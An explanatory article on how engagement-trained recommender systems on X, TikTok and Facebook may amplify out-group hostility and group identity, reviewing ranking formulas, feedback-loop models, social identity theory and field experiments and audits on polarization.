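# How preference-learning systems can amplify group identity and polarization

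## How can a system that learns people's preferences also change them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, line up the next video on YouTube and pick the products on an Amazon page. They infer what people like from what they do, then choose much of what those people see next. If seeing something often enough changes how much people like it, the preferences the system infers are partly a result of what it showed them earlier.

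The concern is greatest for content about groups. If users of a feed tend to react when someone attacks a rival party, nation or religion, a system trained on those reactions will show them more attacks. People who see more attacks may grow more attached to their own side and colder towards the other, and may then react even more. The same concern now applies to language models, which developers train partly on users' ratings. Each step in this feedback loop is plausible but could be wrong, and researchers have tested some steps far better than others.

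### How a recommender learns from reactions

Platforms would like to know whether a feed keeps people happy over months or years, but nobody can trace long-term happiness to a single post. They can, however, immediately record how people engage with each post (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time). In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this as the reason almost every large platform ranks posts by predicted engagement.

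The process starts with a log in which each entry records a user, a post, some context such as the time of day, and what the user did. Engineers fit a model to millions of these entries to estimate the chance of each reaction to a post the user has not yet seen. Roughly, the estimate is based on how similar people reacted to similar posts, with similarity measured mostly by past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that using TikTok for an hour a day for four years leaves records of over half a million videos for one person. Even with this much data, predictions for any single post are poor. He reports that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them. Predictions are much better across a whole audience, so the system can still find content that many people will react to.

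Next comes ranking. X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its code than other large platforms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found four stages. The software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers; it scores them by predicted engagement; it filters out posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe; and it mixes the rest with advertisements. The score itself is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

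S = Σ w_k p_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k (a like, say) and w_k is the weight the company gives that reaction. In the code X released in 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

In a hypothetical example, a holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A jab at a rival party has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55. The jab ranks higher, although it is much less likely to be liked. A reply counts the same whether it is warm or furious. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026, according to Li and Gao. If the like weight did not change, the jab would still rank higher, with a score of 0.21 against 0.10. X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but the model that makes the predictions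 has changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes a January 2026 release in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, estimates the engagement probabilities without hand-made features.

Users react to the ranked feed, the platform logs their reactions, engineers retrain the model on them, and the cycle repeats. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that this distorts the data even if no user changes. People can only react to what they have seen, so a missing reaction may mean that a user disliked a post or was never shown it. Posts near the top also get more attention because of their position. The model can therefore become more confident about a user's taste even when that taste hasn't changed.

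All of this relies on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers people want from what they do. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Netflix began with something close to stated preference, predicting the star ratings viewers would give a film, but most platforms today use behaviour because there is so much more data on it. The two kinds of preference can differ considerably. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site until the company switched to expected viewing time. An audit of X by Milli and colleagues, cited by Li and Gao, found that the ranked timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. That gap alone does not prove that the feed has changed anyone, since people have always looked at things they would rather not have seen.

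### A loop with four links

The full claim, that a preference-learning system can feed group hostility and then learn from the result, has four parts:

1. Content about one's own group or its rivals draws more reactions than other content.
2. The system treats those reactions as preference and ranks similar content higher.
3. Exposure to that content changes users: their attitudes, their sense of who they are, or the accounts they choose to follow.
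4. Their changed behaviour becomes training data for the next model.

Any step in this chain can fail. A feed could amplify hostile posts for years without changing its users, because people are hard to persuade or because they scroll past. A feed could also make people angrier without changing what they click, in which case the next model would have nothing new to learn. Researchers use the term preference shift for a change in what a person wants that results from what a system showed them. They use performative prediction for the wider case of a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts once someone acts on it.

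De Pasquale and colleagues use a small model to show how much depends on the effect of exposure. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1. At each step the system shows content with stance r, and the opinion moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

x_next = (1 − α)x + αr

In this model, agreement produces engagement, so the system maximizes agreement by showing r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 move to about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps. The difference between them grows from 0.04 to about 0.67, and it keeps growing towards 1.

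Nobody in this model starts out extreme, and the system is designed only to show people what they already lean towards. The users become more extreme because the model assumes that exposure moves opinions. If α is zero, the two users stay at 0.52 and 0.48 forever, however lopsided their feeds. Experiments are needed to test whether exposure moves opinions in this way, and by how much. De Pasquale and colleagues also concede that real engagement is messier, since people often react to posts that offend them. A user who replies to an enraging post from the other side may get more such posts, which could just as well push the user away from the poster's view as pull them towards it.

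### Why groups draw people in

Psychologists had studied how group membership influences people for decades before feeds existed. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) reviews the minimal-group experiments that Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran in the early 1970s. In one, participants estimated the number of dots on a page, and the experimenters then gave each of them a fake label, "overestimator" or "underestimator". In another, a coin toss decided the groups. In both experiments, participants then divided points between members of their own group and members of the other. They didn't know who was in either group and couldn't gain anything themselves.

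In Tajfel's experiments, people dividing points between two groups tended to favour their own rather than split the points evenly, and some accepted fewer points for their group if that widened its lead over the other. Tajfel's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) concluded that division into groups may be enough to set off discrimination, even without a history of conflict.

Tajfel and his student John Turner built social identity theory on these results. According to the theory, people's view of themselves comes partly from the groups they belong to, and because they like to think well of themselves, they look for ways in which their own group (the in-group) compares well with another (the out-group). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, for lack of evidence, researchers have largely abandoned the early theory's claim that a flattering comparison raises a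 person's self-esteem. A strong attachment to a group also doesn't lead directly to favouritism, which tends to increase in competitive settings and decrease in cooperative ones. This matters for feeds because a ranking rule can make a public conversation look more like a contest than it is.

Turner's later work, self-categorization theory, deals with when people think of themselves as members of a group. The same woman can think of herself as a human being, as a Catholic or a socialist, or as a distinct individual, and as one of these identities becomes more prominent, the others become less so. Identity salience is how readily a group membership comes to mind and guides judgement in a given situation. Turner and his colleagues held that it depends on accessibility and fit. A category is accessible when something in the situation has just brought it to mind or when the person uses it often.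 Fit is how well the category seems to match what is going on. It is high when the members of each group seem similar to each other and different from the other group, and higher still when people behave in line with the stereotypes of their groups.

Applied to a feed, the theory predicts that a run of posts about the rival party would make party membership accessible. Fit would rise too if those posts showed the rivals at their most typical and most annoying. According to the theory, a person in that state sees herself and others less as individuals and more as interchangeable members of their groups, and takes her cues on what to think and feel from her own side's norms. Turner used this to explain why people's opinions often shift further in the direction their group already favours. However, the theory was not about ranking algorithms, and it does not predict how many posts it would take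 or how long the effect would last.

### Issue positions, group feeling and identity

Arguments about whether feeds polarize people often conflate three outcomes. The first is a change in what people think about issues such as taxes, immigration or abortion, and in how far apart the two camps are on them.

Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40. If a month of hostile posts lowers her rating of the other party to 25, the gap grows to 50, even if her policy views have not changed. The gap would also grow to 50 if she warmed to her own party by 10 points and felt no worse about the other, so it helps to look at both ratings.

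A feed might also make a man's political identity more salient, reminding him twenty times a day that he is a conservative, without changing his policy views or his thermometer scores. The reminders could still affect what he clicks on while the identity is active, and those clicks may be enough for a recommender to learn that he "likes" partisan posts. An experiment that finds no change in policy views therefore does not rule out a change in identity salience or in warmth towards the out-group, and a drop in warmth does not show that anyone has become more extreme on the issues.

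### Three accounts of a hostile feed

Suppose that someone's feed is full of contempt for the other side. There are three common explanations.

There are three possible explanations for why a user's feed is full of angry partisan posts. She may already have enjoyed partisan fights, whether or not she would admit it, and the system detected this. She may have followed the angry accounts herself, in which case almost any way of ordering their posts would give her an angry feed. Or the system may have partly created the taste. She had little interest in such posts until the feed kept showing them to her, and now she seeks them out.

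Narayanan warns against rushing to blame either users or algorithms, because he thinks many of these patterns emerge from the two together. The two explanations do overlap. The user may have discovered half of the angry accounts she follows in recommended posts from strangers, in which case the feed partly shaped her choices. But the explanations predict different results if the ranking changed, so it matters which one explains more.

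*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) gave an early formal treatment of this problem for recommenders. It showed that if people keep averaging their opinions with those of their friends, overall disagreement between friends never grows, no matter how like-minded the friends are. A network split into two camps polarized only when the model included biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

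Dandekar and colleagues then modelled recommenders, using a world in which every book is red or blue. A person's opinion is the share of red books on their shelf. An unbiased person is equally likely to accept a recommended book of either colour. A biased person whose shelf is 60 percent red accepts a recommended red book with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.4. They call an algorithm polarizing if the next book such a person accepts is red with probability above 0.6, so that the shelf tends to get redder.

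One algorithm, SimplePPR, takes many random walks through the network of readers and books and recommends the book it reaches most often. It polarizes even unbiased people, because recommending only the top result turns a modest lean towards one colour in the walks into a strong lean in the recommendations. Another, SimpleSALSA, takes a single random walk and recommends the book where it ends, which polarizes only biased people. Suppose it recommends a red book 55 percent of the time to our reader, whose shelf is 60 percent red. If she is unbiased, the next book she accepts has a 55 percent chance of being red, so her shelf moves closer to an even split. If she is biased, and accepts each colour in proportion to its share of her shelf, the chance is (0.6 × 0.55) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45), or about 65 percent, so her shelf becomes redder. A third algorithm, which recommends a book similar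 to one she already owns, also polarizes only biased people.

The same shift toward red books on a reader's shelf can therefore come from the algorithm alone or from the algorithm and the reader's bias together, and an observer can't tell which by looking at the shelf. The analysis covers a single accepted recommendation, with no retraining afterwards, and "opinion" here means only the mix of books a person owns.

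To distinguish between these explanations in real people, a researcher could start by comparing a user's ranked feed with her chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. If the two feeds are equally hostile on the same day, her choice of accounts explains most of what she sees. If the ranked feed is more hostile, the ranking adds some of the hostility. The comparison cannot show whether the ranking is serving an old taste or creating a new one, because the two look identical on any given day.

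To test whether a system changes preferences or only reveals them, researchers need to change the feeds of a randomly chosen group and wait. After some weeks, they can ask that group and everyone else in the study the same questions, or show them the same posts, outside the feed. If the system only reveals tastes, the two groups should respond alike. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments of this kind at once, turning the ranking algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed and off for people who had been using the ranked one. Testing both directions is useful because if exposure has a lasting effect, such as a new set of followed accounts, turning the ranking off will not simply undo what turning it on did.

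To tell whether a system has changed people's preferences, researchers also need to follow the same individuals over time. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simulated platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. Users in the first group have a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 50 percent in the second. Users who get no recommendation leave, and new users tend to resemble those who remain, so the second group eventually dominates. Someone looking only at the platform's totals might conclude that tastes had shifted, even though many users had left and none had changed their minds.

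Published code is of limited help in studying this loop. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from X's release, and even complete code would describe only the software, not how people respond to it. How those responses feed back into training is even harder for outsiders to study. A direct test would take the reactions of people randomly assigned to different feeds, train a separate model on each group's reactions, and check whether the models rank the same posts differently.

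## Why does training on engagement favour content about group conflict?

A recommender trained on engagement will favour whatever people react to. Whether it favours group conflict therefore depends on whether people react more to posts about their own group, to posts about its rivals, or to neither. The best-known evidence comes from American politics. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to Democrats or Republicans, such as "leftist" or the name of a senator, and classed each word as in-group or out-group based on the account's politics. Then they estimated how shares varied with each kind of word, allowing for factors such as the account's number of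 followers.

Each additional out-group word was associated with about 67 percent more shares. The increase for each in-group word was 5 percent, which was not statistically different from zero. Negative emotional words, which earlier research had treated as a main driver of sharing, were each associated with about 14 percent more shares. The out-group effect was larger for politicians (99 percent) than for news outlets (41 percent). On the Facebook pages of conservative news outlets, however, the effects of in-group and out-group words were similar (37 and 35 percent). In tweets by Democrats in Congress, each out-group word was associated with more than twice as many retweets, and each in-group word with a quarter fewer.

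On Facebook, words about the out-group predicted "angry" reactions about twice as strongly as words about the in-group predicted "love" reactions. A model trained on such reactions can learn to favour posts about the rival party from the account, the wording and the earlier audience, even if no post is labelled as hostile.

Posts that mention the out-group don't always attack it, though. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets reported President Trump's impeachment, and it counted as out-group content because it named him. Share counts also depend on how many people the platform showed a post to, so some of the 67 percent may come from ranking rather than users' preferences. Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who was reacting, so some of the comments may have come from angry members of the group being discussed.

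### Attacks on the rivals and praise for one's own side

Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues (2025) measured hostility itself in *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election*. They used language models to code 25,292 TikTok videos that German politicians and parties posted in the nine months before the vote. Videos with out-group animosity received 49 percent more likes, 57 percent more shares and 79 percent more comments than videos without it. Videos with identity language, such as references to a shared group, received 5 percent fewer views and did not differ significantly in likes, shares or comments.

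The hostile videos also had 37 percent more views, and it is again unclear how much TikTok's own ranking contributed. A rough adjustment for those extra views suggests that the videos got only about 9 percent more likes per view but 31 percent more comments per view. The adjustment is rough because the figures come from separate regressions. When Solovev and colleagues modelled reactions per view directly, out-group animosity was still among the strongest predictors. So was identity language, which suggests that appeals to belonging do get reactions from the people who see them.

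Partisans' posts praising their own side can also draw more engagement than posts attacking the other. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 American partisan accounts in July 2024, the month when Donald Trump was shot and Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. The table shows how much more engagement, in percent, posts received if they expressed solidarity with the account's own side, or hostility to the other, than if they did not.

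| Period in July 2024 | Conservative accounts: solidarity | Conservative accounts: hostility | Liberal accounts: solidarity | Liberal accounts: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting (5–12) | 36 | 43 | 20 | 47 |
| After the shooting (13–20) | 53 | 20 | 3 (not significant) | 55 |
| After Biden's withdrawal (21–29) | 26 | 51 | 91 | 79 |

In an ordinary week, hostility drew more reactions than solidarity on both sides. After a setback for their own party, people reacted more to solidarity, while supporters of the other party kept reacting more to hostility. Among liberals in the last period, solidarity's lead over hostility was small enough to be chance, but the rise in reactions to solidarity from the previous period was too large to be chance.

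Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, found a similar switch after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Before the invasion, words about the out-group predicted engagement better than in-group or emotional words in three of four sets of posts from pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources. Each out-group word predicted between 4 and 23 percent more engagement, a smaller effect than in the United States. After the invasion, posts in solidarity with Ukraine drew the most engagement on pro-Ukrainian pages, and hostility towards Russia mattered less.

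Attacks on the other group usually draw more engagement than praise for one's own, at least in the political material that researchers have studied, but praise draws more when a group feels under threat. A system that keeps retraining on recent reactions would switch between promoting attacks and promoting praise as those reactions changed.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

These studies compare posts that differ in many ways besides their hostility, so an experiment can better isolate the effect of hostility itself. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in July 2022 to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen 391 of them, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It hid anything that a model trained on human ratings predicted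 at least about three in ten raters would call toxic, roughly 7 percent of what the platforms served.

Those users engaged slightly less. An index of time spent, posts viewed, clicks and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was clearest on Facebook, where daily time fell by 1.3 minutes, or 9 percent. Time on Twitter barely changed. The users also spent 22 percent more time on other sites such as Reddit, so if only one platform cleaned up its content, it might lose some of its audience to competitors.

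The posts and comments of users with the filter also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, so exposure seemed to affect behaviour that a platform could later train on. But the material the platforms tried to show them was about as toxic as what they tried to show users without the filter, with average toxicity scores of 0.064 and 0.063. Six weeks of changed behaviour on a desktop computer apparently weren't enough to alter what the recommenders selected.

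Toxicity is a broader category than group hostility. It includes a rude reply in an argument about football, but may not include a polite smear of an ethnic minority. A more targeted experiment on X filtered out posts that attacked political opponents or supported political violence, and its participants, too, spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. In the first experiment, the extension took a moment to work, and the delay might have put people off. *Perception of browser extension* (2026), a trial registration, describes a test of whether it did. Its pilot suggested that delay makes no difference, and the plan is to adjust the original estimates if the full trial finds otherwise.

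People can open the comments under a hateful post out of curiosity and still wish the post had not been there, so engagement with toxic posts doesn't show that people like them. In a second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 4,120 people read a set of posts online. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would need to do a similar task again. They found some evidence that people wanted more if the posts were hateful, but no evidence that swearing made a difference.

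### How hasty clicks produce a biased ranking

If people click on things they would rather not see, a recommender can end up with more group bias than its users would endorse. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) models how this happens, starting from the psychological finding that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. People scroll quickly, so the clicks a platform records may be more biased than the choices the same people would make with time to think.

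They write the chance that a user clicks on a post as

P(click) = logistic(u(1 − b·g))

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The value u is how much the user would want the post on reflection. The marker g is 1 if the author belongs to an out-group and 0 if the author belongs to the user's own group. The bias b is larger when the user chooses in haste.

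When a post has u = 1, the chance of a click is 0.73 if the author belongs to the user's own group. If the author belongs to an out-group, the chance is 0.71 for a careful user with b = 0.1 and 0.62 for a hurried user with b = 0.5. The user values the posts equally in every case, but a system that ranks by clicks will put the out-group author's post lower, and it will put the post lower still when its users are more hurried.

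The penalty works this way only when u is positive. At u = 0, both posts have a 50 percent chance of a click. At u = −1, the own-group post has a 27 percent chance and the out-group post, with b = 0.5, has a 38 percent chance, so the bias helps the out-group author. This is a problem for the formula because any click probability below one half requires a negative u, and by Narayanan's figure, users of most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts. Adding a negative constant inside the logistic function would fix this. With a constant of −5 and u = 1, the own-group post gets a click 1.8 percent of the time and the out-group post 1.1 percent. The argument about haste still holds, but the size of the penalty depends on details that the simple formula omits.

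Up to this point the system only copies its users' bias, but it extends that bias when it predicts clicks on new posts. Nobody has clicked on a new post yet, so the system has to use the average click rate of posts with a similar topic, length and kind of author. The platform doesn't need to record anyone's race for this, because other data can stand in for it. If users are biased against only some out-group authors and the system can't tell them from the others, it predicts fewer clicks for all of them. Bias spreads between users in the same way, since an unbiased user's feed is based partly on the clicks of biased users.

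Averaging can magnify bias as well as spread it. Suppose own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average than out-group posts. Within each group, features the system can observe add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, and everything else, such as how funny a post is, adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If all this variation is independent and normally distributed, a random own-group post has a higher true click rate than a random out-group post about 56 percent of the time. The system's predictions average over the variation it can't observe, so the gap between the groups is still one point on average but is larger relative to the remaining variation. A ranking uses only the order of the predictions, so it places the own-group post higher about 76 percent of the time.

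### The film experiment and the Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste on 981 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each participant chose four films from a list, each recommended by a named stranger. The names suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random, so the films recommended under own-group and out-group names were equally good on average. They gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. They gave the others five minutes, told them this wasn't much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds.

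Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, compared with a base rate of 17.8 percent for films with out-group names. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than out-group ones, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one position higher.

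A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their choices showed no significant own-group preference, whether they were rushed (0.5 points) or not (0.8 points). The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 positions after training on rushed choices and by 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal and enlarge a bias too faint to detect in the choices. Their averaging argument predicts this. But the rushed men were, if anything, slightly less biased than the others, so it is unclear why their data produced the more biased algorithm.

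In 2025 the team registered a larger version with two sets of 1,600 white men, one with a five-minute rush and one with a one-minute rush. The trial mainly tests whether rushing increases own-group preference, and it can reliably detect an increase of 2.1 points (Agan, 2025, registration of *Automating Automaticity*). The increase in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so the new trial could miss the effect unless the one-minute rush makes it stronger. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

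In the same 2023 working paper, Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook in its two largest markets. They compared News Feed, which then ranked friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggested new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post, so the model predicts more bias in News Feed.

In the United States, 662 participants shared their screens on a video call while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed and noted the apparent race of each post's author. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post from 1 to 7. Among posts they rated equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 positions higher on average. The interviewers did the same with friend suggestions for 436 of the participants and detected no difference by race.

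The researchers repeated the audit with 200 people in India, where they defined groups by religion. Posts by friends of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, appeared 1.11 positions higher than equally wanted posts by friends of the other religion. People You May Know again showed no clear bias, although the smaller sample made that result less certain.

For 104 of the American participants, the researchers also looked at the last ten posts each had liked or commented on. Friends of the participant's own race had written 59.9 percent of those posts, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 44.7 percent of the ten posts that participants rated as the ones they most wanted to see. Bias toward participants' own race was therefore strongest in their reactions, weaker in the feed, and weakest in their ratings, as one would expect if News Feed had learned from hasty reactions.

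The gap could have other causes. Friends of the same race may also be closer friends, and Facebook may have ranked their posts higher for that reason. Agan and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded family members, but this doesn't account for close friends who aren't relatives. They also acknowledge that the two Facebook algorithms differed in much more than how quickly people made the choices behind them. The film experiment isolates haste better, but it involved a small algorithm and a choice with low stakes.

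### Were the stated preferences just polite?

The Facebook result depends on participants having truthfully reported what they wanted. Few people would want to tell an interviewer that a Black friend's posts bore them. If white participants rated those posts generously out of politeness, their ratings would be misleading and the ranking might match their real preferences.

Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race. None of the 50 participants they asked about its purpose mentioned race or bias. They add that a participant who wanted to hide a preference would have had to keep a running count of ratings for each group over 60 posts. That claim seems too strong, since someone could rate each out-group friend's posts a little higher without counting.

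Their other reply is that politeness should also have distorted the ratings for People You May Know, where they found no gap. But participants rated how much they wanted to see a News Feed post and how familiar they were with a suggested friend, and it's easier to be polite about the first than the second. The film experiment's evidence that haste increases bias avoids this objection, because it compares what people chose under two conditions without asking them to state a preference. The claim that Facebook's users didn't want the ranking they got still rests partly on answers that politeness could have distorted.

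### Posts by the out-group and posts against it

The Facebook audits and the studies of political posts measured different things. In the audits, g marks who wrote the post. If a Hindu user's feed places a Muslim friend's wedding photos lower, he sees less of that friend, but this doesn't expose him to hostility. Rathje and colleagues looked at whom a post was about. A Democrat whose feed places a joke about Republicans higher sees more hostility, even though another Democrat may well have written the joke.

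A feed could hide the out-group's ordinary posts without promoting attacks on the out-group, or the reverse. Hiding ordinary posts removes contact that might have reduced prejudice, while promoting attacks adds a reason for dislike. The model by Agan and colleagues explains only the hiding. It has no term for what a post says about anyone, so it can't be used to predict how much a feed will promote attacks.

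One post can still combine the two effects. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the hiding experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit with 664 people. Of the toxic political posts that the extension hid and could link to a party, most came from the user's own side. A fellow partisan's attack on the rival side would have an advantage both because of its author's group and because of its target. An outsider's attack on the user's own group would be at a disadvantage because of its author, but it might still gain from angry replies. On X, predicted replies do tend to raise the ranking of posts that clash with users' values.

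Platforms can also learn from negative feedback, such as reports of abuse, but group loyalty affects these reports too. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged comments. They flagged 55.3 percent of abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4 percent of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. The difference is modest, but a system trained on reports would receive somewhat fewer warnings about attacks on a group from its opponents, who are the most likely to enjoy them.

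### Predicting behaviour and inferring what people want

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that all this follows from a confusion about the goal. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos but can't stop once a bag is open, so she buys only small bags. The pantry records that the Doritos always disappear and orders larger bags. It predicts her eating very well, but she eats more Doritos than she wants.

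Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but can observe only behaviour and has to infer the mental state from it. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without knowing how sound travels through water. Similarly, a platform can learn little from a click about what someone wants without some account of how wants lead to clicks. A company that cares only about engagement has no inversion problem, since it only needs to predict behaviour.

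They also argue that more data is not enough by itself, and the click model shows why. Suppose a platform knows that a user clicks on a certain kind of out-group post exactly 62 percent of the time. She may value those posts at u = 1 and have a hasty bias of b = 0.5, or she may value them at only u = 0.5 and have no bias. Both cases give a click probability of 0.62, so more clicks made in the same hurry would not distinguish them. Observing her choices when she takes more time might, because her click rate would rise to 0.71 if slowing down reduced her bias from 0.5 to 0.1, but would stay at 0.62 if she had no bias.

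Even then, someone has to decide which mental state to aim for. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose deliberately, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. The choice is harder for hostile content than for Doritos, because a person might sincerely ask for a feed without toxic posts and feel worse after getting it. In the 2026 hiding experiment, hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and increased loneliness. Hiding a similar share of random posts had no such effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the toxic posts had also told people what their friends and political allies were arguing about.

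## Do deployed feeds amplify hostility towards out-groups?

People often react more to attacks on political rivals than to other posts, but researchers can't tell from these reactions how much hostility a real feed adds. They measure this added hostility, called amplification, by comparing the top of a user's ranked feed with the chronological feed she would have seen at the same moment. If three of her first ten ranked posts attack the other party and only one of her first ten chronological posts does, the ranking has added two attacks.

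An audit that compares a user's ranked and chronological feeds takes her list of followed accounts as given, although earlier recommendations may have shaped it. According to Nature Asia, people who switched to the ranked feed in the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those activists' posts would then appear in the users' chronological feeds too, so an audit would miss part of the ranking's effect.

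Amplification also doesn't show that users dislike what they get. A user may follow a sports reporter who posts both match reports and tirades about the government. She can't follow only the tirades, but if she would choose to, a ranked feed that shows her more of them is giving her what she wants. Researchers have to ask her about individual posts to find out.

### Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023

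In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared posts from Twitter's ranked feed with posts from a chronological one. They recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts, about twenty each, in random order.

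For every post, participants reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered the post political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether its author expressed animosity towards an out-group, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side. The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

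| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity in posts | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all posts | +0.27 |
| Readers' feeling towards their out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' feeling towards their in-group | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
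| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

If one in ten posts in a chronological feed attacked the other party, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations would raise that share to about 17 percent, because a yes-or-no measure with an average of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.3.

The difference in anger was even larger among political posts alone, so the ranked feed wasn't angrier just because it contained more politics. Partisans might misjudge a post's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, and the pattern was similar. The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that a platform would want people to come back.

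The effects on feelings are harder to interpret than the effects on content. Participants rated each side immediately after reading a political post, so the −0.17 may reflect brief irritation. The warmer feeling towards the in-group didn't show up among left-leaning users. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a 2020 election survey. In the sample, 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of those in the survey.

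The last two rows of the table help show whether users would have chosen these posts anyway. Participants liked the ranked feed's posts very slightly more overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The feed that kept people on Twitter longer therefore also showed them political posts they said they wanted less. As in the Facebook audits, though, politeness may have influenced some of the answers.

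### A feed made from users' own answers

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see posts like it, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed, and it was less partisan and had less out-group animosity.

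Almost all of the political improvement came from showing readers less of the other side. The new feed had fewer posts by the reader's out-group and fewer attacks on the reader's in-group, but attacks on the out-group stayed about as common. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. This feed and Twitter's did not differ significantly in how their posts made people feel about either side.

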